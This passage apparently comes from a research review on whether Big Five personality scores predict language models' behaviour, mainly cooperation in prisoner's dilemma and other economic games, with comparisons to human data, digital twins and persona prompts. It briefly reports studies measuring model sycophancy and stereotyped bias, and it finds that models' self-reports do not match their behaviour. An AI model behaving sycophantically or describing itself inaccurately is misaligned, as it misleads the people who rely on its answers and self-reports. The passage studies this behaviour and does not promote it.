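In *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García describes the method as a way to validate an evaluation and "test how well it can predict behaviour in the real world". On this view, each use of a personality score to predict behaviour needs its own test. Most of the negative results are compatible with this view.

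Another defence is that Big Five scores also predict single acts poorly in people. If a trait correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.12, the average correlation between agreeableness and prosocial behaviour in people, a test with 27 independent runs would find a significant correlation in the right direction only about 9 per cent of the time. Finding no significant correlation in such a test would therefore be weak evidence that the scores don't predict behaviour.

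The small number of runs does less to explain the direction of the links. A set of 27 independent runs would show the right direction about 72 per cent of the time if the true correlation were 0.12. Han and colleagues found the right direction 45 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the trait. The figure for agreeableness is consistent with a very weak link, like the one in the human prisoner's dilemma, but also with no link.

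### More specific questions

A year later, the same group examined this defence in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They compared the Big Five with questions about a particular task, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in the card game. Earlier research found that people's intentions correlate with their behaviour at about 0.47, far more strongly than broad traits do. The group tested 11 models on versions of the same four tasks, asking the questions either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one.

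| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The honesty figures are for questions about the model's attitude, and the others are for its intentions. The correlations for social bias were negative (−0.59 and −0.66), meaning that models that expressed a stronger intention to sort words without bias tended to sort them in a more stereotyped way.

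The models' Big Five scores did not reliably predict their behaviour. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, three of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait showed a significant correlation, about as many as chance would produce, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Big Five scores were no better at predicting the behaviour of the large Qwen model that had matched the human pattern in 82 per cent of cases. That model's answers to the specific questions predicted its behaviour well in the same conversation (0.72) but not in a separate one (−0.14).

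The difference between the two columns matters because a model can read its own earlier answers in the same conversation. If it has just endorsed caution, it may then act cautiously, so the questionnaire partly causes the behaviour it seems to predict. The clearest example is sycophancy. The models described themselves fairly consistently from one conversation to the next (0.59), but how sycophantically they behaved in one conversation was unrelated to how sycophantically they behaved in the other (−0.02). For nine of the 11 models, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared when the conversations were separate.

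Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 detailed character descriptions, in case the models had lacked a stable identity. The characters made self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not restore the link with behaviour in any of the nine models.

A questionnaire meant to predict cooperation should therefore probably be about the game or negotiation in which the model will act, and the model should answer it in a separate conversation. This method might still fail, as it did for sycophancy, and these experiments did not include a cooperation game.

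### Comparing models with one another

These experiments are still mostly about changes within a model. Contreras compared 25 models, and addressed the objection that human questionnaires cover the wrong things by using a new questionnaire with 300 items on behaviours typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. The models also replied to 20 ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies.

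The models' questionnaire answers formed five stable traits, but their scores on these traits had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because it only capped the possible correlations at between 0.55 and 0.78. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while raters found it far more guarded than most.

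A model's self-reports may also agree with another language model's ratings because the two models share biases. On responsiveness, a trait close to being a good assistant, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who used only language models as judges could have concluded that the questionnaire predicted behaviour.

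Song and colleagues took real requests for advice or conversation, along with possible replies that people had linked to particular traits. For each of eight open models, they ranked the five traits by how likely the model was to produce the replies linked to them. These rankings had an average correlation of only 0.26 with those from the 44-item questionnaire, while two Big Five questionnaires agreed with each other at 0.77. The correlation for a single model is very noisy because it is based on only five traits, and it ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. The replies are related to the traits, though, since people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they found similar to their own thinking.

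Tests of other attitudes have similar problems. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the models that behaved in the most sexist or racist ways in practical tasks sometimes scored lowest on tests of sexism or racism. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) addresses such gaps by turning questionnaire items into situations in which a model has to recommend one of two actions. This is closer to what an assistant does, but the model still gives up nothing when it recommends a generous act.

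### Cooperation without personas

Games are a more direct test of how cooperative a model is. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games without personas. Ten were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The prompt used neutral letters for the moves and gave the number of rounds. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

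| Models | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| OpenAI's Nano models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 15.1%, 1.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Google's Flash models: Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3 | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning | 39.3% to 39.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus, versions 4.5 and 4.6 | 69.0% to 71.5% |

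Cooperation fell from one generation to the next in OpenAI's small models and rose in Google's. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* tested four models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and also found that developer predicted cooperation better than generation did.

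If a company replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, defection would rise from about 50 to 94 per cent. That would be a drastic change for anyone who relies on the agent, but it is far less than the 33-fold increase Affonso warns of.

The cooperation rates are not all directly comparable, because the models faced different opponents. The 16 mostly cheaper models played one another, themselves and fixed strategies, while the nine more advanced ones played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. A model that defects in response to defection will cooperate less when more of its opponents defect. This could explain part of the gap between Claude Haiku and the larger Claude models. It can't explain the gap between the most and least cooperative models, because in the first round, before any opponent had moved, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time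 and GPT-5 Nano less than 3 per cent.

Models with similar averages can also behave differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in earlier experiments. Most of the cooperative models rarely cooperated after an opponent had defected, but Llama 3.3 cooperated more often after an opponent had defected (22 per cent) than after one had cooperated (14 per cent).

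### Similar scores, different play

Sakai and colleagues tested three OpenAI models with almost identical agreeableness scores. When given no persona, the models played differently against defectors and in the last round. This is the best direct evidence on whether equally agreeable models cooperate alike.

Affonso did not give the models a questionnaire, and tested smaller versions of those OpenAI models. But if agreeableness works in models as it does in people, a difference in it is unlikely to explain the results. GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by 70 percentage points, about five times the difference that the human trend in the prisoner's dilemma implies between people with the lowest and highest possible agreeableness scores.

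Agreeableness might still predict cooperation across models. The link could be stronger than in people, or it could arise because training affects both. The data for a small test already exist. Contreras also gave the 44-item Big Five questionnaire to all 25 models, and Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro had some of the lowest agreeableness scores. Answers to the agreeableness items were not especially consistent with each other (reliability 0.63). Six of the 25 models also played Affonso's games: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1. With only six models, a correlation between agreeableness and cooperation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

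## Models and people compared on the same trait effects

A researcher could test whether agreeableness has the same effect in a model as in people by measuring it in several hundred people, having them play a prisoner's dilemma, and then having a model play the same game once with each person's score. Nobody seems to have done exactly this. Some studies give models the profiles of real people but examine something other than cooperation, while others use people's choices in games but lack their trait scores.

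These studies measure accuracy for individuals, averages and spread, and a model can do well on one and poorly on another. Suppose half of a group gives away $10 and the other half gives nothing. A model that always gives $5 matches the average, but its answers have no spread and are off by $5 for every person. A model that gives $10 or nothing at random matches the average and the spread, but its choices don't predict who gives.

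### Digital twins of real people

A digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person, using a large amount of information about them. Joon Sung Park and colleagues made twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins predicted these people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own earlier answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) call this result encouraging but note that the data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions.

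Peng and colleagues ran a broader test with 1,784 people, 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, 279 of them about personality. The table compares the twins with models that had less information. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the model's answer and the person's, with the gap measured as a fraction of the answer scale.

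| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy hardly improved with more information because a model can get fairly close to most people by giving a typical answer. The correlation is more useful here because it shows whether the twins of high scorers also scored high. A correlation of 0.20 is low, although people's own inconsistency limits how high it could be.

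The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Twins did better than usual on prosocial topics but worse where one answer was clearly more socially desirable. Cooperation fits both descriptions, so these results don't show how well a twin would predict it. They also don't show the effect of any single trait, because each twin received all of a person's answers at once.

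Adding detail to simulated people can make them less distinct. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background. In one Qwen model, the average distance between the internal activations for different personas fell by almost 60 per cent. Pairs of groups that disagreed strongly in human surveys also did not disagree more than other pairs when models played them. Despite its title, the paper is mostly about demographic groups, and it doesn't measure the effects of Big Five traits.

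Researchers can widen the spread by assigning contrasting personas, but then they decide how wide it is. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.3 70B with 764 people in a foraging game. Players chose one of nine locations, and both the reward and the risk of a predator attack rose from the first location to the ninth.

| Players | Average location | Standard deviation |
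|---|---|---|
| People | 4.94 | 1.36 |
| Llama without personas | 4.26 | 0.70 |
| Llama with cautious, neutral and risk-taking personas | 5.48 | 1.89 |

Half of the agents with personas were risk-takers, which explains the group's high average. The standard deviation within each of the three personas was only 0.5 to 0.9. The wide overall spread therefore came from differences between the personas, whereas people vary continuously.

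### Models fitted to people's games

Another approach starts from people's choices and looks for traits that make a model choose the same way. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) used 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten game roles, including those of the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 short profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and recorded its choices. Without a profile, the model nearly always chose one of the same one or two options in each game. The researchers then fitted a mixture of three-trait profiles to the human data for each game, and these mixtures came close to the full range of human choices. A good match on averages and spread is therefore partly a result of the fitting.

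Matching the choices of individual people is a harder test. For each of 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, Jackson and colleagues looked for the single profile that best matched all of that person's choices. With one trait in the profile, the typical error was 13 per cent of the range of possible choices, compared with 29 per cent without a profile. They also fitted profiles to all but one of a person's games and used them to predict the person's choice in the remaining game. The error was 11 per cent higher than that of a conventional machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the same game, while guessing the choice of a random other person gave an error 43 per cent higher. The 11 per cent figure is somewhat optimistic, because it uses the number of traits that worked best for each game.

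When Jackson and colleagues tried the Big Five, agreeableness fit people's choices better than any other single trait, including altruism, fairness and trust. They suggest that it combines elements of all three. Nobody measured these people's personalities, so the result doesn't confirm that agreeableness drives people's choices. People received high-agreeableness profiles because they gave generously, but might have scored average on a questionnaire. Even irrelevant traits, such as liking the colour orange, improved the fit somewhat by making the model's choices vary. The result shows that changing agreeableness moves GPT-4.1 through a range of behaviour that people also display.

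Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, built profiles from what people did in earlier experiments and tested them on new people under new rules. In public goods, bargaining and number-choosing games, a profile with one well-chosen feature matched the distribution of human outcomes better than no profile, and adding more features did not clearly help. When a profile learned from one kind of game was used for another kind, predictions were sometimes worse than with no profile. The researchers compared populations and did not test whether a profile predicts what the same person does next.

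*Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) built personas from 21 economic indicators instead of personality traits. These personas made models behave more like people in the ultimatum game, mostly when the models accepted or rejected offers. Models making offers still differed from people, and the paper suggests adding the Big Five.

### Measured traits side by side

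The closest comparison of trait effects is by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Designing AI-Agents with Personalities*. They gave 276 students a Big Five questionnaire and ten short scenarios, five about taking risks and five about moral dilemmas. Five models then answered the same scenarios with each student's personality in the prompt. The scenarios include starting a business and reporting a friend who cheated on a quiz, but none is a cooperation game.

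The table shows how strongly each trait predicted risk-taking. The numbers are standardised regression coefficients, which are like correlations but with the other four traits held constant. The numbers for models come from prompts with each questionnaire answer written out as a sentence.

| Trait | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.23 | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.19 to 0.35 |
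| Neuroticism | −0.15 | −0.29 to −0.41 |

All three effects have the same sign in models as in people but are larger in models, about three times as large for extraversion. These agents had real students' scores, so their traits were no more extreme than the students'.

However, the coefficients measure each effect relative to the spread of a group's own answers, and the newer models' answers varied less than people's. If a model's answers had half the spread of people's, a coefficient of 0.80 would mean that one standard deviation of extraversion moves the model's answer by 0.40 human standard deviations. That is less than twice the human effect, even though the model's coefficient is more than three times the human one.

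In the moral dilemmas, conscientious students were more likely to follow rules, and most models showed the same effect, but the models' average answers matched people's less well. On the dilemmas about cheating, underage drinking and confidential information, the newer models' answers were on average between 1.4 and 5 points more rule-abiding than people's on a ten-point scale.

The direction of the effects also depended on the format of the prompt. When the prompt gave the same information about each student but presented the questionnaire answers as numbers instead of sentences, GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed some effects in the opposite direction from people's.

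Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, made a similar comparison with questionnaires instead of decisions. They gave models 816 people's answers to 20 Big Five items and asked the models to predict the same people's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress and resilience. The correlations between scales in Gemini 2.5's predictions had the same signs as in the human data but were about 1.42 times as large. All the other models also exaggerated the correlations.

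### From a correlation to a cooperation rate

For cooperation itself, the human and model results come from separate experiments, so comparing them takes some arithmetic. With the human mean of 3.66 and standard deviation of 0.72, moving agreeableness from 1 to 5 covers 4 / 0.72, or about 5.6 standard deviations. The expected rise in cooperation is

rise = r × (standard deviation of the choice) × (standard deviations of agreeableness covered)

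If people cooperate half the time, the standard deviation of a choice between cooperating (1) and defecting (0) is 0.5. Agreeableness correlates with cooperation in social dilemmas at 0.07, so the rise is 0.07 × 0.5 × 5.6, or about 19 percentage points. The rise is largest when choices are evenly split. If 80 per cent of choices were cooperative, the standard deviation would be 0.4 and the rise about 16 points.

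The result depends on which human correlation is used.

| Human estimate | Correlation | Rise from lowest to highest agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated social dilemmas | 0.03 | 8 points |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.05 | 14 points |
| All social dilemmas | 0.07 | 19 points |
| All six games | 0.12 | 33 points |

With three of its five opponents, GPT-5 went from never cooperating at the lowest setting to almost always cooperating at the highest. This increase is about five times the 19-point rise implied by the human trend. The human correlation would have to be 0.36 to imply a 100-point rise.

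The calculation also assumes that each extra point of agreeableness adds the same amount of cooperation. This is hard to check at the low end. A score of 1 is 3.7 standard deviations below the mean, and if scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in 9,000 is that disagreeable. The estimate for the prisoner's dilemma comes from 5,624 people, so it probably includes nobody like that. Someone who gave the most disagreeable answer to every item might defect every time.

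A fairer test would use only trait scores that are common among people. If a model behaves like people in social dilemmas, raising its agreeableness from 2.94 to 4.38, which is from one standard deviation below the human mean to one above, should change its cooperation by about 7 points. A much larger change would show that agreeableness has a stronger effect on the model than on people, even at ordinary levels.

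### The four senses of transfer, trait by trait

The table compares the results of experiments on models with the human averages. Extraversion, neuroticism and conscientiousness have almost no average effect on people's behaviour in games, so a model matches people on these traits if changing them has almost no effect on its behaviour.

| Trait | Sign | Order among the traits | Size | Dependence on the situation |
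|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Matches | Usually first, as in people across all games | Usually far too large | Effect doesn't fade in repeated games as it does in people |
| Openness | Mixed | Too low in some models, too high in others | From almost nothing to far too large | Not tested |
| Extraversion | No clear effect in people | Usually low, as in people | Small in most models | Not tested |
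| Neuroticism | Negative in several models, no effect in people | Too high in several models | Too large in several models | Not tested |
| Conscientiousness | Positive in several models, no effect in people | Too high in several models | Too large in several models | Not tested |
| Honesty-humility | Matches | Above HEXACO agreeableness, as in people | Not comparable | Not tested |

Agreeableness raises cooperation whether it comes from a prompt, steering or a score in a simulated population. Its rank among the traits is less certain, because when people play the prisoner's dilemma, it predicts cooperation hardly better than openness does. A model in which agreeableness matters far more than openness therefore matches human behavior in general but not in the prisoner's dilemma, the game most of these experiments use.

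The results for openness are inconsistent. Raising it made the steered Mistral-Nemo more cooperative but hardly affected the prompted GPT models. In the split-or-steal game, the two characters with high openness cooperated least. In the evolving populations, openness was the best predictor of cooperation when one model was used but not when the other was. Models may not have learned a consistent link between openness and cooperation, which would be unsurprising, since psychologists did not expect one.

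Models and people differ more clearly on conscientiousness. Raising it in Mistral-Nemo increased cooperation, and the conscientious characters in the split-or-steal game were among the most cooperative. The prompted GPT models are closer to people, because changing their conscientiousness had little effect on cooperation.

Neuroticism's effect also differs between people and some models. Higher neuroticism was associated with less cooperation among the Gemini agents and in both kinds of evolving population, but it again had little effect in the GPT models.

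The results for honesty-humility are the most human-like so far, but they come mainly from the dictator game in *Interpolative Decoding*. In people, the effect disappears when giving doesn't reduce the giver's own payoff. Nobody has tested whether the same happens in models, though the experiment would be easy. A model that followed a general instruction to be generous would probably still show the effect.

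### Responses to other players

People's behaviour in repeated games depends heavily on who they play with and what the other person does. If models lack this sensitivity, traits will probably affect them differently from people over many rounds, even if the effects on the first move match.

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5 per cent when their partner kept changing. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round in both conditions. With changing partners, Gemma 7B's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Phi Mini's rose from 28 to 50 per cent. None of the models had an assigned trait, so the study compares average behaviour. It is also small, with only 100 rounds per model and condition, and the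 changing partners had no memory of earlier rounds.

Okada and colleagues found a subtler difference when people or agents foraged in pairs, with each pair placed at the midpoint of its two players' choices. Both people and agents moved towards their partner's preferred level of risk, so the averages looked similar. But people moved more when they were further from their partner, and they adjusted when the partner had just moved towards them. The agents responded only weakly to distance and showed no detectable response to the partner's last move. The personas described attitudes to risk, so the experiment doesn't test the Big Five, but it shows that a model can reach a human-like average without responding to its partner as people do.

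### Why the effects are exaggerated

Extreme settings alone do not explain the exaggerated effects. The calculation above already allows for them, and GPT-5's swing was still about five times as large as the human trend implies. Agents given real students' scores also showed exaggerated effects.

Instruction following probably explains much of the remaining difference between prompted models and people. In another study, Huang and colleagues described agents as high or low on each trait and gave them a second personality questionnaire. Scores from the newer models clustered at the extremes, while those from the older GPT-3.5 were more moderate. The same difference appeared in the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated at the lowest agreeableness setting but GPT-3.5 sometimes did. As models get better at following instructions, their trait effects may become less human-like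 unless the instructions describe ordinary people. Instruction following can't explain the large effects of steering, because the prompt contains no personality description to follow.

People's choices are also noisy, because they get distracted, misread the rules or change their minds. A standard formula for choices shows why the amount of noise matters:

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u / s))

Here u is how strongly a player leans towards cooperation, and s is the amount of noise in the player's choices. If a disagreeable player has u = −0.28 and an agreeable one has u = 0.28, they cooperate 43 and 57 per cent of the time when s = 1, which is the 14-point difference expected in the human prisoner's dilemma. When s = 0.1, they cooperate 6 and 94 per cent of the time. The same difference in u can therefore produce a small effect in people and an almost complete reversal in a model whose choices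 have little noise. Researchers could check this by recording the probability that a model assigns to each move, or by adding noise until its choices are as variable as people's.

Models seem less prone to error than people in games. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 411 people in repeated rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. The most advanced models won more often than people because they tracked the opponent's patterns better. These results again describe average behaviour without any traits, but they make low noise a plausible explanation.

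Liu and colleagues attribute the exaggerated correlations in their study to the models' answers having less noise than people's, and they offer some evidence. When they kept only the people who had not rushed through the questionnaires, the human correlations rose by about 8 per cent. When they added noise to a model's predictions, the exaggeration shrank. But the reliability of the answers averaged 0.75 in people and 0.87 in models, which should make the models' correlations only about 1.16 times as large as people's. Even perfectly reliable answers would make them only 1.33 times as large, less than the 1.42 that Gemini reached.

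Missing information probably accounts for some of the remainder. The models received only 20 answers about each person. Two people with the same Big Five answers may differ in stress because one of them has just lost a job, but a model given only those answers has no basis for predicting a difference. The same limit applies to game-playing agents that differ only in their trait scores.

Real money makes little difference to the effect of agreeableness in people, and people who play for imaginary money still show much smaller effects than models do. The absence of real stakes therefore probably doesn't explain much of the gap between models and people.

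Stereotypes best explain the effects of conscientiousness and neuroticism in models. Removing noise or using extreme settings enlarges an existing effect, but can't create one that is absent in people. Training text contains many descriptions of responsible people who keep their promises and anxious people who fear betrayal, and probably far fewer reports that neither trait predicts cooperation. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models first turned a person's scores into a short character sketch, and that a model given only the sketch exaggerated the correlations about as much as one given the scores. This fits the idea that models portray a type of person, although a sketch based on accurate knowledge would have a similar effect.

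### Whether a match in sign counts as validation

Some researchers find these results encouraging despite the exaggeration. *Interpolative Decoding* presents its dictator-game result as a replication of human research because the traits had the same order as in people. If models get the direction of an effect right, researchers could cheaply try out many experiments on them and then run the promising ones with people. Huang and colleagues recommend their agents for this kind of preliminary research, but not as substitutes for human participants.

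Liu and colleagues go further and treat exaggeration as a strength, because the models that exaggerated the correlations most also predicted individual people's scores best. On this view, a model leaves out distracting detail, as a textbook diagram does. Their evidence that models get the signs of correlations right is also much stronger than a match on one trait, because a model would be very unlikely to guess the signs correctly across a large table of correlations.

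The models exaggerated trait effects by different factors: about 1.4 in Gemini's questionnaire predictions, around three for extraversion and risk-taking, and about five for agreeableness in GPT-5's prisoner's dilemma. Because the factor varies, someone who wanted to correct a new result would first need human data on the same question.

Models may also reproduce a finding because it was in their training data. Peng and colleagues tested whether their twins tend to stick with a default option, as people often do. The twins showed a strong effect in a well-known version of the experiment and none in a new one. Research linking agreeableness and honesty-humility to generosity is widely available, so models could match people on the effects of those traits for the same reason.

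Agreeableness is a particularly weak test of whether a model has learned how people behave or only popular beliefs about personality. Most people would guess that kind people cooperate more, so either kind of model would get the sign of its effect right. Conscientiousness is a better test, because it sounds like a cooperative trait but has almost no effect on cooperation in people. Mistral-Nemo failed this test, while the GPT models passed, but the GPT models' prompts described conscientiousness in terms of planning, so a model that only followed the wording would have passed too.
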